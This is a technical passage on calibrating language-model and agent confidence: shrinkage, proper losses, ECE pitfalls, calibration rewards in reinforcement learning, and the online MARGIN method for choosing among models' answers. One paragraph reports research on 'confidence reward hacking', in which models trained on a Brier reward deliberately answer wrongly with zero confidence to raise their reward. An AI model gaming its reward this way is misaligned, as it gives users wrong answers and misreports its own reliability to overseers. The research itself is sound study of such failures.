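Mimori, Sasada and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration*, used a penalty of this form to predict how often experts disagree. They used 80,610 images of blood cells from patients with a bone marrow disorder. An average of 5.67 medical technologists labelled each image, choosing among 22 cell types. Their method leaves the classifier's probabilities alone and adds a number α for each image. If the classifier's probabilities alone imply that two experts will disagree with probability D, the corrected prediction is

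D × α / (α + 1)

A very large α leaves D unchanged, while an α near 0 means the experts will all agree, even if the classifier can't predict what they will agree on.

Mimori and colleagues add 0.005(ln α)² "for stabilization", and their appendix shows why the fit needs it. Treat α as a free parameter for one image with two possible labels and two experts. If the experts agree, the best α is 0. If they disagree, it is infinite. Every possible outcome sends the parameter to an extreme. For an image the classifier rates 50:50, their penalty brings these values to about 0.1 and 17. The predicted chance of disagreement is then 5% in the first case and 47% in the second, instead of 0% and 50%. (In the real system a neural network computes α from the image, which also smooths the values.)

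The penalty is smallest at α = 1, which halves the predicted disagreement, so this value is not neutral in the sense of leaving the prediction unchanged. It is a convenient midpoint between two extremes, and the choice probably matters little with a penalty weight as small as 0.005. Because the data loss is an average, the penalty's pull toward α = 1 does not weaken as images are added.

Platt scaling has a similar problem. Its neutral slope is 1, but the usual ridge penalty adds the square of the slope, which pulls the slope toward 0. If the penalty has a large weight, every answer gets the same belief. Penalising (a − 1)² and d² instead pulls the map toward leaving confidence unchanged.

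### Caps

A cruder way to handle divergence is to cap the temperature. King and colleagues fitted temperatures by log loss on a development set to check whether their method's advantage remained after recalibration. They used T = 15 whenever the log loss had no finite minimum, as happens when an agent's confidences are all above 0.5 and most of its answers are wrong.

At T = 15, a confidence of 0.9 becomes 0.54 and a confidence of 0.99 becomes 0.58. A cap of 100 would give 0.51 in both cases. The data cannot determine which cap is better, because the loss is still falling when T reaches either one. A cap is equivalent to a prior that is uniform up to the limit and zero beyond it. It prevents numerical problems, but it does not improve an estimate below the limit that is based on too few answers.

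King and colleagues' results also show that stabilising a parameter does not make it fit new work. Their development set mixed synthetic programming problems with office tasks from EnterpriseOps-Gym, and they applied the fitted temperatures to three benchmarks. These are the ECEs for their own confidence estimates and for simply asking a model how likely the agent was to have succeeded:

| Benchmark | Own method, before | Own method, after | Asking directly, before | Asking directly, after |
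|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnterpriseOps-Gym | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| SkillsBench | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.19 |

Agents succeeded on 73% of SWE-Bench tasks but only 39% of EnterpriseOps-Gym tasks. A temperature that suits a low success rate makes beliefs too cautious where the success rate is high.

### Shrinking toward the group

If other agents already have long records, a new agent's parameter can instead be regularised toward their average correction. That average may be a better starting guess than the neutral value, which makes no correction.

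Suppose a new agent says 0.9 on ten answers and gets six right. The unpenalised belief is 0.60. Suppose also that the other agents in the group are mostly overconfident, with an average odds factor of 0.3, which turns 0.9 into 0.73. With a penalty weight of 1, the new agent's belief would be:

| Target of the penalty | Belief with no record | Belief after 6 right out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, θ = 1 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
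| Group average, θ = 0.3 | 0.73 | 0.66 |

Regularising toward the first target, the neutral value, means taking the agent's stated confidence at face value until enough evidence arrives. For models that tend to be overconfident, this is the less cautious choice, even though the word "neutral" suggests otherwise.

The group average, however, depends on which agents are in the group. Adding five models from one developer can change the starting estimate for all the others. If the average is fitted to the pooled answers, the agents with the longest records also dominate it. An underconfident agent that joins an overconfident group starts with a correction in the wrong direction. The neutral value at least does not depend on the other agents.

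Murphy's hierarchical Platt scaling is a working example of shrinkage toward a shared correction, with sources of forecasting questions in place of agents:

b = sigmoid(a · logit(c) + d + δₛ)

All sources share a and d, and each source s has its own offset δₛ. The fit adds λ Σ δₛ² to the log loss, with λ = 1. This penalty does not apply to a and d, so a source with little data gets the shared correction, which may not be close to neutral. Murphy introduced the offsets because the forecaster tended to be overconfident on questions from the prediction market Polymarket and underconfident on those from DBnomics, a collection of economic and other statistics. The method can be applied to agents by giving each agent, rather than each source, its own offset.

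### Blending two sets of parameters

Another approach fits the group and the individual separately and then averages the parameters. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, used it on forecasts from markets, crowds and statistical models for 4,974 questions from nine sources. They fitted Platt scaling once to all the resolved questions and once to each source. For a source with n resolved questions, they gave its own parameters a weight of

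n / (n + 50)

and gave the rest to the shared parameters. The weight is one sixth at 10 questions, one half at 50 and 0.97 at 1,904, the number of questions from Polymarket.

Blending does not by itself prevent divergence, because an infinite individual estimate makes the blend infinite even at a weight of one sixth. Tiwari and colleagues therefore also add a tiny ridge penalty to each fit, which keeps the parameters finite. If an agent gives ten answers at 0.9 confidence and all are right, the penalised fit still raises the belief to 0.9997. If the shared correction is neutral, blending the parameters brings the belief down to 0.96, while blending the two beliefs would give 0.92. An extreme individual estimate thus has more influence when the program averages parameters than when it averages beliefs, so a stronger penalty on the individual fit is a sensible precaution.

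The number 50 is a choice, but a similar weight can be derived from the data. *PEBS* (2026), which deals with differences between human raters, uses the standard formula from empirical Bayes, a family of methods that estimate the prior from the group:

weight on the individual = τ² / (τ² + V)

Here τ² is the variance of the true parameters across individuals, and V is the sampling variance of one individual's estimate. The weight is close to 1 if individuals differ a lot or this individual has a long record.

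For the logarithm of an odds factor, V is roughly 1 / (n p(1 − p)), where p is the agent's accuracy. Substituting this gives a weight of n / (n + k), with

k = 1 / (p(1 − p)τ²)

At an accuracy of 70%, k = 50 is right when the log factors have a standard deviation of about 0.3, which means most agents need a factor between about 0.7 and 1.4. Current language models can differ far more. Judging by their mean confidence and accuracy, the six models in the satellite-image comparison would need factors from about 0.2 for Gemini 3 Flash to 2.2 for Claude Opus 5.5. Their log factors have a standard deviation of about 1.1, which makes k about 4.

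This is a rough calculation from six models on one task, but the difference is large. After 50 marked answers, k = 4 gives an agent's own record a weight of 0.93, while k = 50 gives it 0.5. Using a constant borrowed from forecasting sources would keep the group's correction in place for much too long. With only two or three agents, nobody can estimate τ², so a fixed weight or a neutral target is the practical choice.

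Tiwari and colleagues found that shrinkage helped only slightly in their main method, which combines the outside forecast with those of four language models. The Brier score was 0.0751 with one set of combination weights for all sources, 0.0740 with separate weights for each source, and 0.0738 with separate weights and shrinkage. Most of the sources had hundreds of questions, so there was little noise to remove. Agents with 20 or 30 marked answers each should benefit more. Armstrong's *MARGIN* applies shrinkage at a finer level, to the estimates for individual confidence bands.

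### Choosing the weight

Minimising the loss on the fitting data cannot determine the penalty weight, because that loss is always lowest with no penalty. The usual solution is cross-validation. It splits the marked answers into five parts, fits every agent's parameters on four of them with a candidate weight, and computes the loss on the fifth without the penalty. It repeats this until each part has been held out once, adds up the losses over all the agents, and keeps the weight with the lowest total. Candidates such as 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 are close enough together. All the agents should share one weight, since a record too short to fit a parameter reliably is also too short for choosing that agent's penalty.

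The held-out answers should resemble the future ones. For some of their comparison methods, Tiwari and colleagues chose the penalty weight using the most recent 20% of the available history, then refitted on all of it. This guards against picking a weight that works only when later answers are available during fitting. To choose between a neutral target and the group average for new agents, it makes more sense to hold out whole agents, fit on a few of their answers, and compare the two targets on the rest.

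Related answers should be kept together, either in the fitting data or in the held-out data. Murphy's calibration test held out one forecast at a time, so forecasts of the same question for other dates could remain in the fitting data. Murphy warns that the results may therefore be optimistic. Such a leak also favours too weak a penalty, because fitting the noise in one forecast helps to predict its near-duplicates.

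The exact weight often makes little difference. Murphy kept λ = 1 without tuning it, after seeing little change within a factor of ten. Tiwari and colleagues tried values from 10 to 200 for their constant, originally 50, while also varying the strength of their ridge penalty. The best combination improved the Brier score by only 0.0001. But both studies had far more data per group than most agents will have.

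Cross-validation also needs a proper loss. With a one-sided loss, a collapsed correction has zero loss on the held-out answers as well as on the fitting data, so cross-validation would select a regularisation weight too small to prevent belief from collapsing.

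## Solutions that look calibrated but say nothing

A proper loss has its lowest expected value when the belief equals the true probability, and a penalty on the fitted parameter limits the damage from a short record. Neither ensures that an agent's right answers get higher beliefs than its wrong ones. An agent that is right 60% of the time and reports a confidence of 0.6 on every answer has an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5. An observer could use the 0.6 to choose this agent over a weaker one, but not to decide which of its answers to check.

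This constant is the best available estimate when an agent's confidence is unrelated to whether its answers are right. Giving every answer the agent's overall accuracy then minimizes both the Brier score and log loss, and Platt scaling will fit a slope near zero. The constant is a failure only when the agent's confidence contained information that the fitting or training discarded, but the ECE is zero in both cases.

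### Splitting the Brier score

A decomposition that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973 makes the difference visible. Group the answers by belief. If group k has nₖ of the N answers, a belief of bₖ and an accuracy of aₖ, and the overall accuracy is p, then

Brier = Σₖ (nₖ / N)(bₖ − aₖ)² + p(1 − p) − Σₖ (nₖ / N)(aₖ − p)²

The first sum is the calibration error. The base-rate part, p(1 − p), depends only on how often the agent is right, so no choice of beliefs can change it. The last sum measures discrimination, and it lowers the score when some groups are more accurate than others.

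Another agent assigns 0.9 confidence to half its answers and 0.3 to the other half, and is right 90% and 30% of the time, respectively. Like the constant agent, it is right 60% of the time overall. The last row shows what happens if it assigns 0.8 and 0.2 to the same answers instead.

| Stated confidence | Calibration error | Base rate | Discrimination | Brier | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
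| 0.6 always | 0 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 or 0.3 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 0.8 or 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.81 |

Being 10 points underconfident on every answer adds a penalty of 0.01, while giving up all discrimination adds 0.09. ECE reverses this ranking and scores the constant better than the agent that reports 0.8 or 0.2.

### Choosing parameters by ECE

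The same reversal can happen during fitting. Platt scaling with a = 0 and d equal to the log-odds of the agent's accuracy gives every answer the same belief, and its ECE on the fitting record is exactly zero, the lowest possible value. A curve that uses the agent's confidence will usually differ from the observed accuracy at some confidence level, so minimising ECE would favour the constant. Temperature scaling has a narrower version of this problem, in which an infinite temperature gives an ECE of zero for an agent that is right half the time.

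Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, tried this on purpose. They measured a popular image classifier's accuracy on 10,000 images, then used that accuracy as its confidence for each of 40,000 others. They call this mean replacement.

| Correction | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 0.094 | 0.65 | 0.227 |
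| Temperature | 85.1% | 0.026 | 0.57 | 0.220 |
| Mean replacement | 85.1% | 0.002 | 1.45 | 0.275 |

The constant scores more than ten times better than temperature scaling on ECE. The trick doesn't show up in accuracy, because the classifier's predictions haven't changed. Chidambaram and Ge list several influential papers that reported little besides accuracy and ECE, and recommend always reporting a proper loss as well. They also recommend plotting how often each confidence level occurs, since good calibration at a level the model almost never uses matters little.

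The losses in the table cover all 1,000 image categories, and mean replacement also flattens the probabilities of the categories the classifier didn't choose. That flattening causes some of the increase in loss, so a constant confidence by itself does less harm than the table suggests.

They also warn against the opposite choice, scoring only the confidence in the chosen answer. A classifier with 1,000 categories could always pick a wrong one, giving it a probability of 0.002 and every other category just under 0.001. The squared error of its confidence would be 0.000004, which is almost perfect, but its Brier score over all the categories would be about 1.

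When an agent's answers are always wrong, an observer's belief of 0.002 in them is accurate, and the low loss correctly reflects that. The loss is misleading as a way to rank agents, because its base-rate part is largest at an accuracy of 50% and is zero at 0% and 100%. For example, an agent that is right 5% of the time and always says 0.05 scores 0.048, far better than the 0.15 of the agent that says 0.9 or 0.3.

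### When the model can change its answers

A scaling parameter doesn't change a model's answers, but reinforcement learning does, because it samples responses, scores them with a reward, and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If the reward is only the negative Brier score, a model that would be right 40% of the time gets −0.24 on average for honestly reporting a confidence of 0.4. If it deliberately answers wrongly and reports a confidence of 0, it gets 0, the highest possible reward.

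Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking. In their experiments, models did it on some questions when the reward allowed it, but rewards designed to prevent it worked. Tan and colleagues also derive a test for rewards based on a proper loss. When confidence is near zero, a right answer must get at least as high a reward as a wrong one. The Brier reward fails this test because it gives −1 to the right answer and 0 to the wrong one.

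Adding a point for correctness fixes this. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call the result reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR:

reward = y − (c − y)²

For an answer with probability p of being right, reporting a confidence of p still maximizes the expected reward, which is then p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model should give its most probable answer and report p as its confidence. The log loss does not work here because it is unbounded. If the reward is one point for a correct answer minus the log loss, a deliberate error has a higher expected reward on any question the model would get right less than about 65% of the time. Damani and colleagues show that a similar reward can be built from any bounded proper loss.

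Their main experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, often with some of the relevant paragraphs removed. The last row of this table is calculated from the accuracy.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Correctness only, plus a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
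| RLCR's answers, constant confidence of 0.621 | 62.1% | 0.50 | 0.235 | 0 |

The model trained only on correctness has a Brier score and an ECE equal to its error rate, as it would if it were completely certain of every answer. RLCR lowered the Brier score by 0.16, but giving every answer the same well-chosen confidence would have lowered it by about 0.135. The remaining 0.025 comes from telling right answers from wrong ones, which is a real improvement but much smaller than the drop in ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 suggests.

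*Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, a news article from the researchers' department, MIT EECS, reports that calibration error fell by up to 90%, which matches the result on HotpotQA. On six datasets the model had not trained on, the ECE was 0.21, compared with 0.46 after training on correctness only and 0.40 before any training. The improvement is substantial, but 0.21 is still poor.

### Why training can get stuck

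RLCR's reward is highest when the model's confidence is calibrated, but training may not reach that optimum. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trace the problem to the confidence values a model uses before training. In three open models they tested, fewer than 5% of responses had a confidence below 0.5, and wrong answers got high confidence too.

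Reinforcement learning can only reward values that the model samples. Wang and colleagues prove that the push on any confidence value is

(how often the model states it) × (its expected reward − the average expected reward)

Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on a type of question, but states a confidence of 0.95 in 99% of its samples and 0.6 in the other 1%. Stating 0.6 earns 0.12 more reward on average, but the gradient toward it is only 0.0012 because the model so rarely states it. If the model stated each value half the time, the gradient would be 0.031, about 25 times as large. Fitting Platt scaling by log loss avoids this problem because every graded answer affects the fit and the loss has no local minimum other than the global one.

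Training Qwen3-8B with RLCR lowered its ECE, but its AUROC did not rise during training. The model mostly moved probability among a few values it used often. After training, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of maths problems than on an easier one, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower. However, the trained model's average AUROC over eight maths benchmarks was 0.82, compared with 0.72 for the original, so the stagnation was not total.

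To fix this, they add supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. For each question they sample 50 responses, and set each response's target confidence halfway between the success rate on that question and the response's own score, which is 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. They then draw equally many examples for every target value, so the model gets used to the whole scale. Starting RLCR from this model cut the ECE on the maths benchmarks from 0.145 to 0.086 and raised AUROC from 0.82 to 0.86. On eight general reasoning benchmarks, the fine-tuning alone lowered the ECE from 0.47 to 0.25, but AUROC worsened from 0.66 to 0.61.

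Liu and Wang (2026) found in *Think Through Uncertainty* that rewarding a model for both factual accuracy and calibration in long answers with many claims led it to give every claim high confidence. They explain that two sampled answers differ mainly in which claims they make, so the difference in reward only weakly reflects how well calibrated the claims are. They instead trained the model on pairs of answers that make the same claims with different confidences. A later stage improves factual accuracy without applying its reward to the confidence tokens. AUROC on one benchmark rose from 0.54 to 0.67.

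### Pulling confidence away from the extremes

Some researchers add a term to the loss to prevent collapse. Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026), in *Just how sure are you?*, trained two small models to answer questions about medical images. They calculated the target for each question as the fraction of ten sampled responses that were right. With the Brier loss, they report, confidence in practice collapsed toward extreme values, even though the optimum was this fraction. They therefore added an anchor loss, (c − 0.5)²:

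λ(c − target)² + (1 − λ)(c − 0.5)²

The confidence that minimises these two terms is λ × target + (1 − λ) × 0.5. In the main configuration for one model, MedGemma-4B, λ was 0.2, which would confine confidence to between 0.4 and 0.6. Senoglu and colleagues kept it from staying in that range with another term, which penalised the model if its confidence did not change by as much as its accuracy did when each question was shown with a black image or altered answer options.

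On OmniMedVQA, the benchmark MedGemma trained on, AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 and the Brier score fell from 0.219 to 0.111, but the ECE worsened from 0.146 to 0.184. The trained model was right 80.5% of the time with a mean confidence of only about 0.64, and a pull toward 0.5 would produce such underconfidence. A rival method had an ECE of 0.050 but an AUROC of only 0.69. An observer should still prefer the trained model, because a per-agent map can correct its underconfidence afterwards but can't make the rival better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

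They chose λ mainly by AUROC. This criterion would not select a constant confidence, but it also does not measure how far the anchor has shifted the confidences. In their ablations, they removed the term for changed images and options, which cut AUROC to 0.74, but they never removed the anchor alone. So it is hard to know whether the anchor prevented the collapse.

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained an agent to state, at every step of a long task, the probability that the whole attempt would succeed. The reward was 1 − (c − y)², with an optional spread term, 4wc(1 − c), meant to keep confidence from collapsing onto 0 or 1. "Spread" is a slightly odd name, since the term is largest at 0.5 and pulls everything toward the middle. The best confidence becomes

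c = (p + 2w) / (1 + 4w)

With w = 0.1, an agent that is certain to fail should report a confidence of 0.14. Hathidara also tried a dispersion term, which rewards confidence values that are far from the average across several attempts at the same task.

In live training on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, the ECE over all steps fell from 0.42 to 0.115 with the spread term and to 0.054 with the dispersion term. With the spread term, mean confidence was 0.16 although only about 5% of steps belonged to successful attempts, which is roughly the bias the formula predicts. But the formula predicts too high a confidence for the first three steps, so it doesn't fully explain the results. Over those three steps, AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.76 with the spread term and to 0.79 with the dispersion term.

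The harm from the spread term is clearest in a separate test on recorded attempts at WebShop, a simulated shopping site. As the term's weight increased from zero to the highest value tried, the share of confidences between 0.2 and 0.8 rose from 64% to 93%, and AUROC fell from 0.75 to 0.56. That test used a reward for ranking rather than the Brier reward. Confidence had not collapsed without the term, and no live experiment used the Brier reward alone, so there is little evidence that the term was needed. The collapse that did occur came from PPO, a training algorithm that learns an estimate of future reward. The agent stopped producing readable confidences, so the program filled in 0.5 each time and AUROC was exactly 0.5.

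### Exposing an empty solution

The quickest check is to count the distinct belief values and compute their standard deviation. For perfectly calibrated beliefs, the variance equals the discrimination part of the Brier score, so beliefs that are all the same have zero discrimination. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) applied the same training to two model families. The Qwen model had a very low ECE but used only a few values, mostly low ones, while the Llama model used a wider range.

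An agent's confidence can vary without indicating whether its answers are right. An agent that picks 0.9 or 0.3 by coin flip, and is right 60% of the time whichever it picks, has a Brier score of 0.33, worse than the 0.24 it would get by always reporting 0.6. This is why *CALIBER* (2026) reports AUROC together with ECE and the Brier score. AUROC needs to be computed separately for each agent, because two agents with different constant beliefs can have a pooled AUROC well above 0.5. It also needs a margin of error, which *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) gets by resampling whole questions, since repeated answers to one question are not independent.

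Even a high AUROC can come from a trivial signal, such as the step number. Over all steps of the ALFWorld tasks, Hathidara's untrained agent had an AUROC of 0.74. A rule that only lowers the confidence score as the step number rises had an AUROC of 0.82, because failed attempts run longer. In the first three steps that rule is no better than chance, so the agent's gains there are more convincing.

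The remaining check compares the agent's Brier score with p(1 − p), the score of a constant equal to its accuracy. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) uses the skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the two. It is zero for the constant and negative for anything worse. Here are some of the trained models (the values for the constant and the skill are calculated):

| Model and test | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier | Constant | Skill |
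|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR, HotpotQA | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.235 | 0.11 |
| Senoglu and colleagues' MedGemma, OmniMedVQA | 80.5% | 0.93 | 0.111 | 0.157 | 0.29 |
| Same model, MedXpertQA | 23.4% | 0.51 | 0.257 | 0.179 | −0.43 |
| Liu and Wang, biographies | 65.9% | 0.68 | 0.268 | 0.225 | −0.19 |

Liu and Wang's model scores worse than a constant confidence would, but its AUROC shows that its confidence helps separate correct answers from incorrect ones. The confidence is too high or too low overall, which a scaling parameter can fix. On MedXpertQA, a set of very hard medical questions, confidence contains no such information for a scaling parameter to recover.

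The constant has an unfair advantage on MedXpertQA, though, because it uses the accuracy on that test, whose questions MedGemma had not trained on. Without marked answers from the new task, the fairer comparison is a constant carried over from OmniMedVQA, where MedGemma's accuracy was 0.805. That constant would have scored 0.505 on MedXpertQA, about twice as bad as the model's 0.257. The model's confidence did fall on the harder benchmark, even though it did not distinguish wrong answers from right ones there.

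## Learning corrections from a running stream and using them to choose answers

A correction fitted once on a fixed record becomes outdated when the questions change. MARGIN, which Armstrong designed for groups of models that answer the same questions, instead revises each model's correction after every marked answer. It then uses the corrected confidences to choose one of the answers. The October 2026 version of the paper tests both the corrections and the choice of answers, mostly on programming tasks.

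### One update by hand

MARGIN divides the confidence scale into three equal bands: below 1/3, from 1/3 to 2/3, and above 2/3. For each model and band it keeps two running averages, the accuracy A and the stated confidence C. Both start at the middle of the band, which is 0.833 for the top one. When the model gives an answer with confidence c in that band and the outcome y arrives, both averages move 4% of the way toward the new values:

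A ← 0.96A + 0.04y

C ← 0.96C + 0.04c

The correction is the ratio γ = A / C, so MARGIN is the ratio map fitted separately in each band. The ratio starts at 1, so confidence stays unchanged until the first outcome arrives.

Suppose a new model gives a wrong answer with confidence 0.9. A falls to 0.96 × 0.833 = 0.800, and C rises to 0.800 + 0.036 = 0.836. The ratio A/C is then 0.957, so the model's next answer at 0.9 gets a belief of 0.86. If the first answer had been right, A would have risen to 0.840 and the next belief would be 0.904.

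A single mistake barely changes the model's belief, but repeated mistakes add up. If the model's reported confidence stays at 0.9 and it is right 40% of the time, its belief averages about 0.57 after 25 answers, 0.46 after 50 and 0.41 after 100.

MARGIN adapts to new work by halving the influence of each outcome every 17 answers. Because older outcomes fade, the accuracy estimate stays about as uncertain as a plain average of 49 answers, however long the stream runs.

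A band with few answers has an unreliable ratio, so MARGIN blends it with the model's overall ratio. If the band has n answers, its own ratio gets a weight of

n / (n + 100)

and the overall ratio gets the rest. Say a model has 20 answers in the middle band, with a ratio of 0.5, and 180 in the top band, with a ratio of 0.8. Its overall ratio is about 0.78. The middle band's own ratio gets a weight of one sixth, so the blended ratio is 0.74, and a confidence of 0.5 becomes a belief of 0.37 instead of 0.25.

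This shrinkage has no effect on a model that uses only one band, because its overall ratio is the same as the band's ratio. Language models mostly state high confidence, which may be why changing the constant from 100 to anything between 0 and 1,000 moved the ECE by less than 0.001 on BigCodeBench, the hardest of the programming benchmarks.

Finally, MARGIN multiplies the new confidence by the blended ratio, caps the result at 1, and adds up the results for each answer. It chooses the answer with the largest total. If two models give the same answer with corrected confidences of 0.4 each, their total of 0.8 is enough for MARGIN to choose that answer over a third model's at 0.7. These totals are voting weights, not probabilities, and can exceed 1.

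Two programs count as the same answer only if their text is identical, apart from line endings and blank lines at the start and end. Different models will rarely write identical long programs, so on hard programming tasks the vote probably often amounts to picking the model with the highest corrected confidence.

### Why failures should not count for more

It is tempting to let the accuracy estimate fall quickly after a mistake and recover slowly, so that a model has to earn back trust. Armstrong proves that this biases the estimate. Let a be the rate after a right answer, d the rate after a wrong one, and θ the model's true accuracy in the band (not the odds factor, which used the same letter). The estimate then settles, on average, at

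aθ / (aθ + d(1 − θ))

A rises by a(1 − A) after a right answer, which has probability θ, and falls by dA after a wrong one, which has probability 1 − θ. On average, A stops moving when θa(1 − A) = (1 − θ)dA, and solving for A gives the formula. This value equals θ only when a = d. With a = 0.02 and d = 0.08, a model that is right 80% of the time gets an estimate of 0.5.

Dividing the top and bottom by a gives θ / (θ + w(1 − θ)), where w = d/a. This is also the belief that minimizes the expected squared loss when the loss on falsehoods is multiplied by w. The two match because each update moves A down the slope of the squared error (A − y)², so making the rate four times as high after failures has the same effect as multiplying their loss by four.

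The theorem assumes independent outcomes and fixed accuracy. Armstrong also tried unequal rates on real streams, and how much calibration worsened depended on how often the models were right. With a = 0.02 and d = 0.08, the ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.27 on short Python exercises that the models mostly solved. On BigCodeBench, where they mostly failed, it rose only from 0.13 to 0.17, which could be due to chance.

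The formula predicts roughly this pattern, with an estimate that is 32 points too low at 75% accuracy and 17 points too low at 25%. On BigCodeBench, reacting quickly to failure also helped because the models had just come from easier tasks. Swapping the two rates there was much worse, with an ECE of 0.40.

### When the workload changes

Armstrong collected answers and stated confidences from 18 models, all well behind the current frontier. Nine models from the Qwen, DeepSeek, GPT-OSS, MiniMax and GLM families ran in the cloud. The other nine, including Llama, Phi and Mistral models, ran locally in compressed form.

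The tests of changing workloads used the nine cloud models. Each model first answered an easier set of questions, with every answer marked, and then a harder set. MARGIN and five rival methods kept what they had learned from the easier set and continued updating on the harder one, always scoring an answer before seeing its outcome. The two programming tests started with short Python problems from HumanEval or MBPP and ended with 144 tasks from BigCodeBench. The third test moved from MMLU science questions to harder business questions from MMLU-Pro, and the fourth from school mathematics (GSM8K) to competition problems (MATH). The table gives the ECE on the harder set.

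| Method | Belief in a new answer | HumanEval to BigCodeBench | MBPP to BigCodeBench | MMLU to MMLU-Pro | GSM8K to MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Stated confidence | 0.668 | 0.668 | 0.187 | 0.262 |
| MARGIN | Confidence × blended ratio | 0.130 | 0.119 | 0.029 | 0.035 |
| Online Platt | Logistic curve, one small step per outcome | 0.153 | 0.134 | 0.032 | 0.046 |
| Decayed histogram | Accuracy in one of ten bins, recent answers count more | 0.281 | 0.251 | 0.072 | 0.051 |
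| Sliding histogram | Accuracy in one of ten bins, last 200 answers | 0.411 | 0.379 | 0.072 | 0.087 |
| Window ratio | Confidence × accuracy / mean confidence, last 200 answers | 0.414 | 0.385 | 0.074 | 0.081 |
| Window accuracy | Accuracy over the last 200 answers | 0.435 | 0.404 | 0.069 | 0.083 |

MARGIN clearly beat all five rival methods on both programming benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro it clearly beat four of them, but the comparison with online Platt scaling was inconclusive. On MATH, only its advantage over online Platt scaling was statistically significant, and barely so. When Armstrong scored the original HumanEval and MBPP programs against more tests, none of the ten comparisons was conclusive.

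MARGIN won on BigCodeBench mostly because old answers lose their influence on it faster. Three of the rival methods use the last 200 answers, but each model had only 164 HumanEval tasks followed by 144 BigCodeBench tasks. Even at the end of the test, a full window still contained 56 HumanEval outcomes.

MARGIN's remaining error is also nearly all delay. With an update rate of α, a fraction (1 − α)^k of the initial error is left after k answers. Each model gave about 132 usable answers on BigCodeBench. Averaging that fraction over 132 answers and multiplying by the raw error of 0.668 gives a prediction for the ECE, which can be compared with the values Armstrong measured after HumanEval:

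| Update rate | ECE predicted from delay alone | ECE measured |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.10 |

Delay causes almost all of the error until the rate reaches 0.08, where noise in the estimates starts to matter. At a rate of 0.005, which gives MARGIN a memory about as long as the windows of the five competing methods, it did worse than all of them. Using several bands didn't help here either, since one band gave the same ECE as three. Ten bands raised ECE by about 0.03, presumably because there were then fewer answers in each band to learn from.

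The experiment is good evidence that forgetting quickly helps after an abrupt change, but weak evidence for the rest of MARGIN's design. Armstrong fixed all the settings in advance and tuned none of the methods, which is fair in one sense, but a shorter window might have closed most of the gap. The best rate also depends on the stream. Doubling the rate to 0.08 helped on BigCodeBench but raised the ECE from 0.036 to 0.049 on the longer HumanEval tests, where little had changed.

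Starting BigCodeBench with no history reversed the ranking, and four of the five other methods then had a lower ECE than MARGIN, by 0.04 to 0.09. MARGIN initially assumes that the models' stated confidence is accurate, and it needs 17 answers to halve the weight of that assumption. A method that uses a window of past answers replaces the assumption after the first outcome. A higher update rate for the first few answers would be an easy fix.

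### Choosing among 18 programs

Better calibration is useful to a coordinator only if it leads to better choices. Armstrong tested this separately, with all 18 models and no earlier history, by running the same voting rule once with raw confidences and once with corrected ones. In the table, a "pair" is two models' answers to the same task, one right and one wrong. The figure for pairs is how often the right answer had the higher confidence, with ties counting half.

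| Benchmark | ECE, raw | ECE, corrected | Pairs, raw | Pairs, corrected | Chosen answer right, raw | Chosen answer right, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 0.128 | 0.020 | 46.5% | 81.7% | 94.5% | 95.3% |
| MBPP | 0.175 | 0.019 | 49.9% | 81.3% | 87.9% | 92.3% |
| BigCodeBench | 0.727 | 0.130 | 42.4% | 63.4% | 13.9% | 27.9% |

The coordinator chose a correct answer 4.3 points more often on MBPP and 14.0 points more often on BigCodeBench. The gain of 0.8 points on HumanEval was inconclusive.

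On BigCodeBench, the more confident models were less accurate, which makes raw confidence an unusually bad guide. This inversion may be partly specific to this group of models. Among the nine cloud models alone, the more confident answer in a pair was right 45.7% of the time, which is not clearly worse than chance. Armstrong could not determine the cause or rule out that some replies were cut off.

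Raw confidence also produces many ties, because many models output the same high number. The leading answers were tied on 62% of HumanEval tasks, 60% of MBPP tasks and 79% of BigCodeBench tasks. The program broke these ties in order of the models' names, which puts MiniMax-M2.5 first and most of the small local models near the end. This probably inflated the raw vote's score on HumanEval. With ties broken at random instead, the gains from correction are 8.8 points on HumanEval, 10.6 on MBPP and 12.8 on BigCodeBench, all clearly above zero.

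A good part of the benefit, then, comes from having a sensible way to break ties between models that all claim near certainty. A coordinator could break those ties using each model's accuracy alone. Armstrong's selection test compares MARGIN only with raw confidence, so it does not show whether a coordinator would choose better answers with corrected confidence than with accuracy. The test also does not compare the group with its best single member. Armstrong has not released the code or the data, so nobody else can run these comparisons on the same answers.

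### When only the chosen answer gets marked
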